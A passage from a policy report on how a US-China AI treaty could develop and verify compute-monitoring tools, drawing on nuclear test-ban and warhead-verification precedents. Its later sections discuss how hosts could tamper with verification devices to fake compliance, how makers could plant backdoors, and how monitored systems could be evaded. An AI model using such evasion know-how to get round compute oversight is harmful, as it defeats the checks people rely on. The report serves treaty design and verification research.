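where a depends on the rock around the explosion and along the path of the waves. Suppose b is 0.75 and an analyst uses a value of a that is 0.3 too low. The estimated yield is then too high by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5, and a test of exactly 150 kilotons looks like one of about 377.

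Those numbers are illustrative, but Ifft describes a real dispute of this kind in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*. British seismologists estimated lower yields for Soviet tests than their American colleagues did, because they better accounted for differences between the rock at the Soviet and American test sites. The two groups argued for years before experts accepted that the British estimates were more accurate.

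Ifft, who was deputy head of the American delegation, explains that the negotiators expected some uncertainty and dealt with it in two ways. They agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. They also agreed to exchange data on the rock at their test sites and the yields of past tests, which would have made estimates more accurate. But the exchange depended on ratification, which political disputes delayed until 1990.

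In 1976 both sides promised to respect the 150-kiloton limit, even without the verification they had considered essential. American newspaper columnists published leaked accusations of Soviet cheating. Scientists could not refute them, because the measurements were consistent with yields both above and below the limit. Decades later, Ifft still did not know whether the Soviet Union had ever exceeded it.

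In 1986 President Reagan offered to negotiate further limits on nuclear testing if the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, first helped to fix the treaty's verification. Gorbachev accepted, but according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*, Washington wanted to use a method called CORRTEX and Moscow wanted seismic measurements. In December 1987 they agreed to try both at each other's test sites.

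To use CORRTEX, engineers lower a coaxial cable into a hole near the one that holds the nuclear device. The shock wave crushes the cable on its way to the surface, and instruments record the wave's speed. Close to the explosion, that speed depends on the yield. The method avoids much of the uncertainty of distant measurements, but a rival's technicians have to work near the explosion site.

The two governments tried the methods in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August, and American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 14 September. *Lab-to-Lab*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, describes this as the first opportunity for scientists from the two countries' nuclear weapons laboratories to work together. On the day of the second explosion, the White House said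 in a statement (Reagan Library, 1988) that CORRTEX had proved effective and nonintrusive. The White House had favoured the method all along, so Ifft's report that both sides were satisfied is better evidence.

A new 1990 protocol to the treaty required each side to announce its tests in advance. The other side could inspect tests above 35 kilotons, measure those above 50 kilotons from a nearby hole, and record specified tests at three seismic stations in the testing country. In *Verification of the Threshold Test Ban*, Panofsky judged these measures adequate but expected them to cost a significant fraction of what the tests cost.

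The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990, more than 16 years after the two leaders signed it. Soviet inspectors monitored two American tests before the United States stopped testing in 1992. American inspectors never monitored a Soviet test under the new rules, because the Soviet Union had conducted its last test in October 1990.

The negotiators also lacked a tool for telling weapons tests from peaceful nuclear explosions, which the Soviet Union used for excavation and for putting out oil-well fires. They wrote rules that didn't require one. Any explosion at a declared weapons test site counted as a weapons test, and any explosion elsewhere came under a separate treaty, signed in 1976, with the same 150-kiloton limit on each explosion. An AI treaty could similarly apply one rule to everything a declared data centre does, instead of distinguishing AI research from other work on the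 same chips, though this would restrict some harmless work.

### The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty

In July 1958 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to study how to detect violations of a ban on all nuclear tests. They agreed that tests in the atmosphere and the oceans would be easy to detect. Underground tests were harder, because their seismic waves can resemble those of a small earthquake.

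*The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) describes a British proposal for 160 to 170 monitoring stations. The network would have correctly identified 90 per cent of earthquakes equivalent to five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have had to investigate the rest, which Soviet scientists put at 20 a year and American scientists at 100. Nobody built the network, and the Soviet leadership resisted inspections. In 1963 President Kennedy settled for a treaty that banned all nuclear tests except underground ones.

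By then the United States was already funding the missing research. In 1958, at the State Department's request, the president's science adviser appointed a panel on seismic methods to support the negotiations. According to the National Academies, the panel conceived what became the seismic part of Project Vela. The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) records that the Defense Department began the wider programme in September 1959 and funded it through its Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA).

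At the time, most of the world's seismological observatories lacked properly calibrated, uniform instruments. Vela established a worldwide network of standardised seismographs and put detectors for nuclear explosions on satellites. ARPA also paid for a 110-kilometre-wide array of seismometers in Norway, where the geology was good for recording Soviet tests.

Vela was a national programme, so the United States could run it without Soviet consent. Systematic joint work came later. Console recounts that two Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, came away from a 1973 meeting of experts convinced that occasional meetings would never produce a monitoring system. They wanted a standing group with a mandate from governments.

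The disarmament conference in Geneva created one on 22 July 1976, the Group of Scientific Experts. Its job was to specify an international system for detecting and identifying seismic events. American scientists attended from the first session, and Soviet scientists joined within about a year. The group continued to meet after Reagan cancelled talks on a comprehensive test ban, and it ran three large trials:

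| Trial | What participants tested |
| --- | --- |
| 1984 | Exchanging short summaries of seismic signals, mainly over links built for weather data |
| 1991 | Exchanging full recordings, with data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia |
| 1995–2000 | A prototype of the treaty's data centre in Arlington, with more than 50 countries taking part |

The trials mostly used natural earthquakes, so the scientists could test the system without anyone exploding a bomb. The technology also improved while they worked. Their first exchanges in the 1970s went by telex at about 80 bits a second, and by 1991 they were sending 3.1 megabytes a day.

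Governments negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty between 1994 and 1996, while the third trial was starting up. Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, report that the negotiators drew heavily on the group's results. Ringdal and Mykkeltveit were members of the group, but the prototype data centre did pass its software to the treaty's permanent centre in Vienna, which supports their account.

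The treaty was adopted in September 1996, 37 years after Vela began and 20 years after the group first met. Unfamiliar technical problems were not the main cause of the delay. Richards and Zavales write in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* that the most important technical issues had all become apparent between 1958 and 1963.

The treaty also provides for tools that its negotiators did not yet have. Article IV, paragraph 11, commits the parties to cooperate in improving verification and in examining the "verification potential of additional monitoring technologies", such as satellites and the detection of electromagnetic pulses. According to an American analysis, the Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV*, the parties would have to agree before any such technology became part of the system. The next paragraph promotes the exchange of verification technology, but in the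 American view it does not oblige the United States to share anything sensitive.

Paragraph 11 sets no budget or deadline and names no device the parties must build. Other paragraphs demand more, creating an international monitoring system and requiring the treaty organisation to pay for most of it. The parties had to build a large network, but they already knew how its main instruments worked.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not in force because some of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so, but its preparatory commission has already built most of its monitoring network. By late 2021 the commission had certified 303 of the 337 planned facilities, and Ringdal and colleagues report that the system detected all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017. The order was reversed for the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, whose limit applied for years without its verification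 system.

### Information barriers

An information barrier lets an instrument measure a secret object and reveals only the answer to an agreed question. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such barriers in the Trilateral Initiative, announced in September 1996. They wanted the IAEA to be able to confirm that nuclear material removed from weapons programmes did not return to them. Some of the material was still in secret forms, including weapon components, and under the Non-Proliferation Treaty the two countries could not let inspectors learn how to make a weapon.

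Shea, in *The Trilateral Initiative*, who headed the IAEA's office for the project, explains how they arrived at the design. They first looked for an instrument that would be incapable of picking up secrets, and found none. They then decided to use sensitive instruments behind a barrier. The instruments would measure gamma rays and neutrons from a sealed container to establish whether

- it contained plutonium
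- it had at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240, as the plutonium in American and Russian weapons does
- the mass of plutonium was above an agreed minimum.

The inspector would see only "pass" or "fail". The trusted data centre that Harack and colleagues propose for AI verification would work on the same principle.

A pass did not prove that the container held part of a warhead. The three parties considered verifying this but decided it would raise far greater security concerns. To set sample sizes, they also had to decide how much cheating would matter, and they used a working figure of about 1 per cent of the monitored stock.

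By November 2001 the United States and Russia had nearly finished negotiating a model verification agreement. Their joint working group with the IAEA later reported finding "no technical problem" that would prevent the IAEA from carrying out such a mission. But the new Bush and Putin administrations had less interest in the project. Shea wrote in a later conference abstract that they decided to "call it a success, and walk away". The project ended in 2002.

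Shea ran the IAEA's part of the project, so he had reason to blame politics more than technology, but he acknowledges that technical disagreements between the two countries slowed the work and that significant practical problems remained. Scientists continued the work after 2002 and demonstrated a prototype for plutonium in 2009, but no treaty has used it.

Britain and Norway later built information barriers together. Britain had offered in 2005 to work with other countries on verifying warhead dismantlement, and research with Norway began in 2007. Hoibraten (2011) describes the UK-Norway Initiative as the first collaboration in this field between a state with nuclear weapons and one without.

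The partners jointly designed two prototypes and tested them in June 2009 at a mock dismantlement facility in Norway, according to a report by the UK-Norway Initiative (2010). They swapped roles for the exercise, with Norway playing a nuclear-armed host and the British team playing inspectors from a state without nuclear weapons.

The first field test took place about two years after research began, much sooner than in the other cases. But Britain and Norway are allies, and neither had much reason to sabotage the device. They were also testing a method on a small scale, not equipping a country's nuclear facilities. Work on the barrier continued until at least 2015, with a focus on how to build technology that both parties could keep confidence in, a question that designing the prototypes together had not settled.

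### What the precedents support

| Case | Missing tool | Who worked on it | Time taken | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | An agreed way to measure yield | Each side, followed by a joint experiment | 14 years from signature to the experiment | In force from 1990, but used on only two tests |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | A network that could identify underground tests | The United States, then an international group | 37 years from the start of Vela to adoption | Network operating, treaty not in force |
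| Trilateral Initiative | A way to check secret nuclear material | The United States, Russia and the IAEA | 6 years | Model agreement, never used |
| UK-Norway Initiative | A jointly designed information barrier | Britain and Norway | About 2 years to the first field test | Prototypes, no treaty |

Governments developed verification tools before, during and after negotiations, and sometimes with no treaty under negotiation. Political interest affected the pace more than engineering did. After more than a decade of argument, the Joint Verification Experiment took nine months from the agreement of December 1987 to the second explosion. The Trilateral Initiative lost its political support as its technical work was nearing completion. Governments can also never develop the tools, as the Biological Weapons Convention shows.

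Better tools can still make new agreements possible. Harack and colleagues credit new ways of verifying missiles with helping the United States and the Soviet Union reach their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites the Joint Verification Experiment as an example of Cold War rivals working together, and concludes that verification may be a particularly suitable area for joint AI research. amodo, an engineering firm that works on verification hardware and so has a commercial interest in it, names both Project Vela and the Joint Verification Experiment as models for AI.

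These examples are good evidence that rivals can do technical work on verification together, but weaker evidence that a treaty would commit them to do so. In the Joint Verification Experiment, the two governments jointly tested methods that each side already had, rather than inventing new ones together. Soviet scientists even had their own system similar to CORRTEX. The governments agreed to these joint tests 13 years after signing the treaty.

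Paragraph 11 is the closest precedent for a treaty commitment, but the parties added it to a verification system that already had working prototypes. An AI treaty could easily include a similar promise to improve its verification tools. If its parties relied on inventing the main device together after signing, they would go well beyond what the earlier parties did in any of these four cases.

### How chips differ from explosions and warheads

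Countries cannot stop underground explosions from sending out seismic waves, so American scientists could improve their monitoring from Norway. Data centres emit no comparable signal that would show outsiders what their chips are computing. A national programme like Vela could develop devices for AI chips, but a rival country would still have to let someone install them.

There are also far more AI chips, about 20 million worldwide, than the 2,000 or so nuclear tests that countries carried out before the comprehensive treaty. Countries could afford verification that cost a significant fraction of the price of a test because it covered only a few large explosions a year. If verification added even 10 per cent to the cost of chips, the owner of 10,000 H100s would pay about $31 million more at 2025 prices. That owner would usually be a private company, whereas governments controlled the test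 sites and warheads covered by earlier treaties and could open them to inspectors themselves.

Companies replace chips quickly, too. If a chip lasts four years, the 14 years between the Threshold Test Ban Treaty and the Joint Verification Experiment would cover more than three generations of hardware. Plutonium-239 emits the same gamma rays now as it did in 1996, but a verification device designed for one generation of chips might not work with the next.

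The commercial market does help verification research in one way, because scientists can openly buy AI chips and try out verification devices on them, whereas Britain and Norway had to build a mock weapons facility. Amodo is already preparing a pilot that combines network taps with reruns of declared work on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The Group of Scientific Experts ran its first global trial, using ordinary earthquakes, ten years before treaty negotiations began. Engineers could likewise test AI verification on ordinary commercial computing long before governments agree on a limit.

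## How an AI treaty could commit its parties to joint development

Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, parties agree only to cooperate in examining new monitoring tools. The MIRI draft goes further by making an international agency responsible for developing them. In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the agency "will lead research and engineering" on better ways to monitor and verify chip use, and the parties will support its work. This already commits the parties to joint development, but the provision is only two sentences long and leaves the details to a future annex.

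### What the MIRI draft provides

Under the web version, the agency would have a permanent staff, the Technical Secretariat, with a division for verifying chip use. The Secretariat would choose and update the verification methods. Its head would propose each change to the Executive Council, which would decide by majority vote if it did not reach consensus within 24 hours. The parties could therefore adopt a new device without amending the treaty or ratifying it again.

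The council in this version has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. A majority could approve a device that the United States or China distrusted, but the vote would not make that country believe the device's readings. Scher and colleagues start with a council of only those two countries. Either country could then refuse a device it distrusted, but could also block a good one to win concessions on something else.

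Members would pay for the agency on a scale derived from the UN's, under which the United States currently pays 22 per cent and China about 20. The draft reserves no money for verification research and mentions test beds only among the activities that members may fund voluntarily.

Another article restricts research into faster or more efficient AI chips. Engineers who build a verification feature into a new chip have to redesign part of the chip, and they might improve its performance in the process. The annex would need to state which changes they could make.

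### The parts of a fuller commitment

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, worked out many of the practical details in its August 2026 recommendations on managing AI systems that do AI research. The recommendations mainly describe a US programme, so applying them to a treaty requires some inference. The table separates the sources' proposals from the inferences made here.

| Part of the commitment | What the parties would agree | Basis |
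| --- | --- | --- |
| Duty to develop | The agency leads research and the parties support it | MIRI draft |
| Shared specification | What the devices must prove and what they must not reveal | IFP for a US programme; treaty version inferred |
| Open designs | Publish the designs and reward people who find flaws | Bucknall and colleagues |
| Funding | Each party pays a set share, with a fixed sum for verification | Shares from the MIRI draft; fixed sum inferred |
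| Joint test sites | Engineers from both sides work on the same equipment | IFP for a US programme; joint version inferred |
| Adversarial testing | Each side tries to defeat a device before anyone relies on it | IFP for a competition; treaty condition inferred |
| Interim measures | Inspectors watch the chips, and owners switch off any they cannot verify | MIRI draft |
| Triggers for installation | Owners install a device once it passes agreed tests | Inferred |
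| Rule for failure | What happens if no device passes by a set date | Inferred |

The specification has to come first, because different claims need different devices. amodo gives three examples: that chips are only running finished models, that a model is one that passed certain tests, and that training follows agreed code and data. The firm says it needs companies and governments to tell it which claims matter most. IFP says some rules may be impossible to verify even in principle, such as one allowing a certain kind of training only if its purpose is to make AI safer.

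A specification for the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP might require a system to detect a banned run on declared chips with 95 per cent probability within two days. The system might also have to make no more than one false accusation per data centre in ten years, slow the chips by less than 5 per cent, and reveal only whether the operator had passed. These figures are illustrative. With real ones, engineers in both countries would know what to build, and neither government could easily raise its demands later as an excuse to reject a device.

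Test sites need expensive equipment. According to IFP, an advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack can cost more than $3 million, and an ideal cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions. US export controls would also apply to a joint site, since Chinese engineers would be handling American chips. The US government has approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, so a site equipped with H200s might give China little it couldn't already buy. But IFP wants tighter controls on chip sales to China, and a treaty would probably need an explicit exemption for test equipment.

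### Testing by rivals

IFP proposes a competition to rehearse a treaty. Each team, which could be a company or a national AI institute, would get a small cluster and run real AI work on it. The teams would make mock agreements, for example to run finished models but not train new ones. They would fit verification devices to their own clusters or, if both teams agreed, to each other's. They could win prizes by breaking an agreement without getting caught, or by proving that another team had broken one.

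A treaty could require similar tests before anyone relied on a device, but governments would have a motive that prize competitors lack. A government that found a flaw in a device both sides were going to use might keep it secret in order to cheat later. Let G be what it would gain from the flaw if its rival did not know about it, H what it would lose if the rival did, and r the chance that the rival had found it too. If reporting the flaw gets it repaired and is worth zero, the government should report it when

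r ≥ G / (G + H)

If G and H are both 3, the government reports the flaw only if it thinks there is at least a 50 per cent chance that its rival knows about it. If G is still 3 but H is 9, a 25 per cent chance is enough. A government that thought its own hackers were much better than its rival's would expect this chance to be low and would stay silent. This is a reason to let outsiders attack the device as well, since they might report the flaw whatever either government wanted.

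Passing a test is also only limited evidence that a device is secure. If 20 independent teams attack a device and all fail, the chance that another equally skilled team would succeed could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. With 60 failed attempts, the upper limit falls to about 5 per cent. But IFP warns that no mock competition could match what the most capable states might do to defeat a real agreement. The tests would therefore have to include each side's intelligence specialists, who may be reluctant to show their rivals what they can do.

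### When to install devices, and what to do if none works

If the treaty set a fixed date for installing devices, chip makers would know when to be ready, but the parties could be forced to install a device with known flaws. Requiring installation only after a device passes its tests avoids this problem, though no device might ever pass. The parties could combine the two by installing each device when it passes and setting a date to review the treaty if none has. In 2025 Harack and colleagues thought verifying rules for data centres could be possible "within a few years if serious efforts are made", which is a rough guide to when the review might be held.

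Because amodo expects verification tools to become more robust and precise in stages, a treaty could attach a separate permission to each stage. For example, developers could carry out approved training with fewer inspectors once network taps and reruns had passed their tests, even if on-chip mechanisms were still years away.

Until then, the MIRI draft would require parties to power off any chips that inspectors could not verify. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a blogger who says he is not an expert, expects a treaty signed today to work in roughly this way, with data centres mostly shutting down until verification tools let them restart. IFP warns that without better tools, governments that agree to "pace" AI development might have to pause it instead.

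The power-off rule gives some parties a stronger reason than others to finish the devices. IFP estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing as China. If all chips had to stay off until a device passed, the United States would lose far more from each month of delay, and China could be tempted to keep finding faults in the device. If the treaty instead lapsed when development failed, a government that regretted signing could escape its obligations by obstructing the research.

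A compromise could let each country run only the same share of its chips, perhaps a fifth, under close inspection until a verification device passed its tests. Each would then have four-fifths of its computing power to regain. The United States would still lose more computing power, but China would have a larger stake in the device's success than if the few chips it was allowed were all it wanted to run. The treaty could also require a party that rejected a device to explain its objection to independent engineers, who would try to reproduce the fault.

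### What rivals can share safely

Joint research could help a rival. Bucknall and colleagues assess the risks of cooperation in four areas of AI safety research: verification, shared protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. They ask whether cooperation would advance dangerous AI capabilities generally, help a rival catch up or pull ahead, expose sensitive information, or give someone a chance to do harm.

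| Risk | Why verification research does fairly well | What could still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advancing AI in general | Proving how much compute a run used does not make the model better | Some mathematical methods could reveal new properties of a system |
| Helping a rival's AI | The parties can limit checks to information they already share | A check could reveal something useful about a model |
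| Exposing secrets | Some devices work without knowledge of the AI chip's design | On-chip mechanisms may require detailed knowledge of the chip |
| Creating opportunities for harm | Open development makes sabotage easier to find | A rival could insert a backdoor that lets it fake compliance |

Bucknall and colleagues cite the Open Skies Treaty as a precedent for limiting what a check reveals. The treaty let members fly over each other's territory with certified sensors of an agreed resolution, so each country knew in advance how much detail the others could see.

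They judge that it is easier to cooperate on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations. Protocols mostly record knowledge that everyone already has. Infrastructure is riskier because a rival could use shared computers or software to build more capable AI. Some evaluations, such as tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, directly involve national security secrets.

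Bucknall and colleagues' favourable rating covers more than hardware. It also applies to watermarks on AI-generated images, audits whose results outsiders can confirm, and mathematical proofs about software. Checking compute use is only one part of the field, and it is the part where cooperation is most likely to require knowledge of advanced chips. Their analysis therefore supports joint work on off-chip devices more strongly than joint work on mechanisms built into the chip. A team can develop a power meter or network tap without knowing what is inside the AI chip, but a team adding a security feature to the chip needs that knowledge.

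Even an off-chip device can create security risks. Inspectors who install it may learn about a data centre's security, and IFP notes that some verification mechanisms could give attackers new ways into a facility. A treaty could reduce these risks by having engineers develop devices at a test site that holds no valuable models, and by letting the owner's staff install them under observation.

The ratings reflect the judgement of more than 20 researchers rather than a measured comparison, and they cover the risks of cooperation without estimating the benefits in each area. None of the researchers lists an affiliation with a Chinese institution, so the paper is weak evidence of what Beijing would be willing to share. A meeting of Western and Chinese academics in Venice also identified verification research as a possible area for cooperation, which suggests some interest. American and Chinese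 academics also have plenty of experience working together, and China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers since 2017.

### Work under way in 2026

In *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support the development of tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, according to amodo. As amodo presents them, such tools would let the United States and China slow down together without relying on trust.

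IFP responded with a plan for how the US government might organise the work. It says that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification. IFP proposes a consortium led jointly by industry and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body. The consortium would decide what the devices should be able to verify and by when, fund engineers, run the test sites and competitions, and coordinate construction of a pilot data centre whose work outsiders could check. Separately, the defence research agency DARPA would fund complete prototypes, following the example of Project Vela.

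IFP proposes a smaller role for other countries. It recommends that the United States and China use their AI dialogue to discuss which verification technologies they would use, and whether they would audit each other or rely on a third party. Each would then develop the technology at home. IFP also suggests that the ten members of an international network of AI institutes work with China's counterpart on common techniques. The outcomes the two governments published in September covered only an exchange of views and an incident channel, so they have not publicly taken up the proposal to discuss verification technologies.

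Two companies are already building test systems. amodo's H200 pilot uses the rounding-tolerant test by Karvonen and colleagues. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has fitted verification equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat it. That team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures, which makes them more credible than a company's tests of its own product. amodo's description of the two projects includes no results from either.

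Anthropic published a different kind of tool, FlashProve, in November. It produces a cryptographic proof that a particular model generated a particular reply, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). The company built it with researchers at two universities and the firm StarkWare, and anyone can download and inspect the code. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models' Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that such proofs could help check compliance with rules on pacing AI.

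Proving a reply with FlashProve still takes about 72 times as much computing per chip as writing it, so an operator could not prove every reply. If a verifier asked for proof of one reply in 1,000, chosen at random, the operator would need about 7 per cent more computing. The published system covers only replies from finished models, and its developers tested it on just one, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. It would not detect a secret training run on other chips.

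### Building together or publishing afterwards

The work under way in 2026 is mostly national or private. A treaty could build on it by having its parties design new devices together, or by having one country develop a device and publish the design for the others to examine.

The main argument for designing verification devices together is that each side would have more reason to trust them. Bucknall and colleagues recommend cooperating from as early a stage as possible, because a device depends on many layers of hardware, software and procedure, and each side needs to be able to check all of them. Engineers from both countries could also make sure that a device worked with both countries' equipment, since a tool designed around Nvidia's chips might be of little use in a data centre full of Huawei's. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification Tech*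 (2026) reports that China is sceptical of Western verification technology. It traces this scepticism to a dispute over Nvidia in 2025, after American lawmakers suggested tracking AI chips and disabling them remotely. Free Times is a weak source for Beijing's views, but the suspicion is easy to understand.

Sharing costs is a weaker argument for joint development. In describing Plan A, a treaty proposal from the AI Futures Project, Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial verification hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars. Prototypes would cost far less, and either government could afford to build them alone.

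National development can start immediately, without an agreement on who does what. International projects can be slow, and Bucknall and colleagues mention that ITER, the fusion reactor that rival powers are building together, is nine years behind schedule. IFP concedes that American involvement could make foreign governments trust a device less, and that ideally those governments would take part or at least be able to observe, but it considers a quick start more important than international support.

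Whether that is the right choice depends on how likely the rival is to accept the result. Suppose national development takes N years and joint development takes J, and that the two countries start again together if the rival rejects the national design. If a is the chance that the rival accepts it, starting nationally is faster on average when

N + (1 − a)J < J, which means a > N / J

If national development takes two years and joint development takes four, starting nationally is faster on average only if the other side is more than 50 per cent likely to accept the result. If the countries could reuse enough of the national work to finish a joint version in two more years, starting nationally would take no longer even if the other side were certain to reject the result. IFP's preference for speed therefore makes most sense for research that a later joint project could reuse, such as test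 methods, open code and studies of how devices fail. It makes less sense for a finished device that the other side has to accept or reject as a whole.

There is a precedent for sharing a national design with a rival. Bucknall and colleagues recount that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. But each country used them to protect its own weapons, not to get information about the other. A rival has to be able to trust a verification device's readings, so publishing the design may not be enough.

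Because FlashProve is published, outsiders can read its code and check the mathematics behind it. But according to Help Net Security, Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the formally proved protocol and the working code all match. Someone has to compare them by hand. For a physical device, the other side would also have to confirm that it was built to the published design.

Third, the countries could agree on a specification and then build devices separately. Bucknall and colleagues would call this separate work "coordination" and use "collaboration" for work the parties do together. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* describes a similar approach, in which a unit inside a single AI project would develop verification tools and seek international cooperation on standards. Under a treaty, each country could bring its own device to the joint test site, as the United States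 and the Soviet Union brought their own methods to the Joint Verification Experiment.

For off-chip devices, the most practical form of joint development seems to be for each country to design the instrument it relies on to watch its rival, and to let the rival examine and attack it before installation. Neither country would need to share the design of its AI chips. On-chip mechanisms are harder to develop separately, because the chip's maker has to build them in, and American companies make most of the world's AI chips.

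## Whether both sides could trust the same device

A verification device would sit in one side's data centre and report to the other, so both governments would have reason to distrust it. The inspecting side would fear that the host might tamper with the device so that it reports permitted work while the chips train a banned model. The host would fear a backdoor, a hidden way in that the device's maker could use to spy on the data centre or switch off its chips.

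Measures that protect the device from tampering can make it harder for the host to trust. If the maker seals the device so that the host cannot alter it, the host will also find it harder to check for a backdoor. Constant reporting would help inspectors notice tampering sooner, but Harack and colleagues point out that it also gives attackers another route into the system. O'Gara and colleagues, who drew on a 2024 workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers, list protection against well-resourced attackers and privacy for chip owners among the unsolved problems.

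### Tampering by the host

How strong a device has to be depends on who might attack it. Ansari distinguishes three kinds of attacker:

| Attacker | Realistic attacks | Protection that would be enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies avoiding rules or fees | Changing software or disguising the work | Security features that chips already have, properly enforced |
| Well-resourced groups that are not states | Physical attacks on selected chips | Making cheating more expensive than complying |
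| States | Altering chips in specialist laboratories, or planting a backdoor during design or manufacture | Making sure that attacks leave evidence |

Verification hardware for a treaty between the United States and China would have to resist attacks by states. Manufacturers designed the protections on today's AI chips for cloud customers who share machines, not for that threat, and researchers with physical access to commercial chips have defeated some of these protections.

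Ansari argues that verification hardware can be useful without being tamper-proof. A state's laboratories could alter some chips, but altering thousands one at a time would be implausibly expensive. The device would only need to be tamper-evident, so a state that attacked its own chips would risk discovery. Nuclear inspectors use seals that work this way. A host can break one, but the next inspector should be able to tell.

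This reasoning suits a FLOP limit, because a banned run of 10²⁴ FLOP would occupy about 1,000 H100s for a month. It suits some other rules less well. Aarne and Petrie note that a few compromised chips could be enough to break rules on adapting or deploying a model, and that one might be enough to get a powerful model out of the monitored system. The reasoning also assumes that each device takes separate effort to defeat. If a laboratory could take one device apart and learn how to defeat the rest, tampering with thousands would take little more effort than tampering with one. Giving each device its own secret keys would reduce this risk but would not protect against a shared design flaw.

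Inspectors also have to find the evidence of tampering. Aarne and Petrie propose that they examine randomly chosen devices, using a registry of who owns each one. The devices would log when they were switched on and off, and owners would have to explain any gaps. Harack and colleagues suggest also sending each device a coded message every few seconds, which would leave the host little time to tamper with it unnoticed. But chips often break down, and if 5 per cent of a site's 10,000 chips failed each year, more than one a day would stop replying without having been tampered with. Inspectors would need other evidence, such as camera footage, to distinguish a fault from an attack.

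Auditors of AI companies face a similar problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of confidence that an outside audit could provide. At level three, auditors would detect most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs, but they would have to assume that their monitoring equipment worked as intended. Level four is for cases where they cannot assume this, and Brundage and colleagues think it may eventually be needed to verify cooperation between the United States and China. At level four, several audit teams would work independently, sharing no tools or suppliers. They would destroy samples of hardware to look for tampering, and specialists would attack the verification tools.

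In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged that neither level three nor level four was yet feasible. They thought level four might be possible by late 2027 if significant investment began soon, but were uncertain. Level four covers much more than verification hardware, including a company's staff, decisions and safety practices. Their judgement is therefore strong evidence that nobody can yet provide this level of assurance for a whole company, but weaker evidence that a device cannot yet check one narrow claim.

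### Backdoors and the dispute over Nvidia's H20

A dispute in 2025 showed how hard it is for a chip maker to prove that it has not built in a backdoor. On 31 July, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. The regulator pointed out that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking features, and claimed that, according to American AI experts, Nvidia already had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely. Its announcement gave no technical evidence that the H20 contained such features.

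On 5 August Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published a statement that its chips had no backdoors, kill switches or spyware, and never should. He argued that a built-in kill switch would give hackers and hostile governments a weakness to exploit. His example was the Clipper chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access that the US government promoted in the 1990s. Researchers found serious flaws in it. Later in August, Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid Nvidia's H20 chip.

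Beijing also wanted Chinese companies to buy domestic chips, so the accusation may not reflect what its security officials believed. But Nvidia had no good way to disprove it. A full inspection would destroy the chip, and Harack and colleagues know of no method for proving that two leading-edge chips are identical. Even if Nvidia had handed over the H20's complete design and Chinese engineers had found nothing wrong with it, they could not have confirmed that every chip in Chinese data centres matched it. A government could therefore reject a verification device because it suspected a backdoor, or claim to suspect one as an excuse.

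In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, and members of both parties introduced a version in the House. The bill would require advanced chips to have a location-verification mechanism before they could be exported, starting within 180 days of enactment. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supported the bill, also wanted to prevent chips from starting up if they were not properly licensed under export rules. In July the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring location checks.

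Congress had not passed the Chip Security Act by the end of 2025, and Ansari's April 2026 review of existing compute rules lists no requirement that chips report their location. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that could show which country a chip was in. Optional software is easier to accept than a feature built into the chip, but it would not locate chips whose owners wanted to hide them.

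Some verification hardware researchers have proposed the kind of feature that worried the Chinese regulator. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable location checks could let the US government trace smuggled chips and deactivate them in countries under export controls. Petrie presented his 2024 design for offline licensing as a way to enforce those controls. A device with this history would be difficult to present to Beijing as neutral. Treaty parties would probably need a separate design without features for enforcing export controls.

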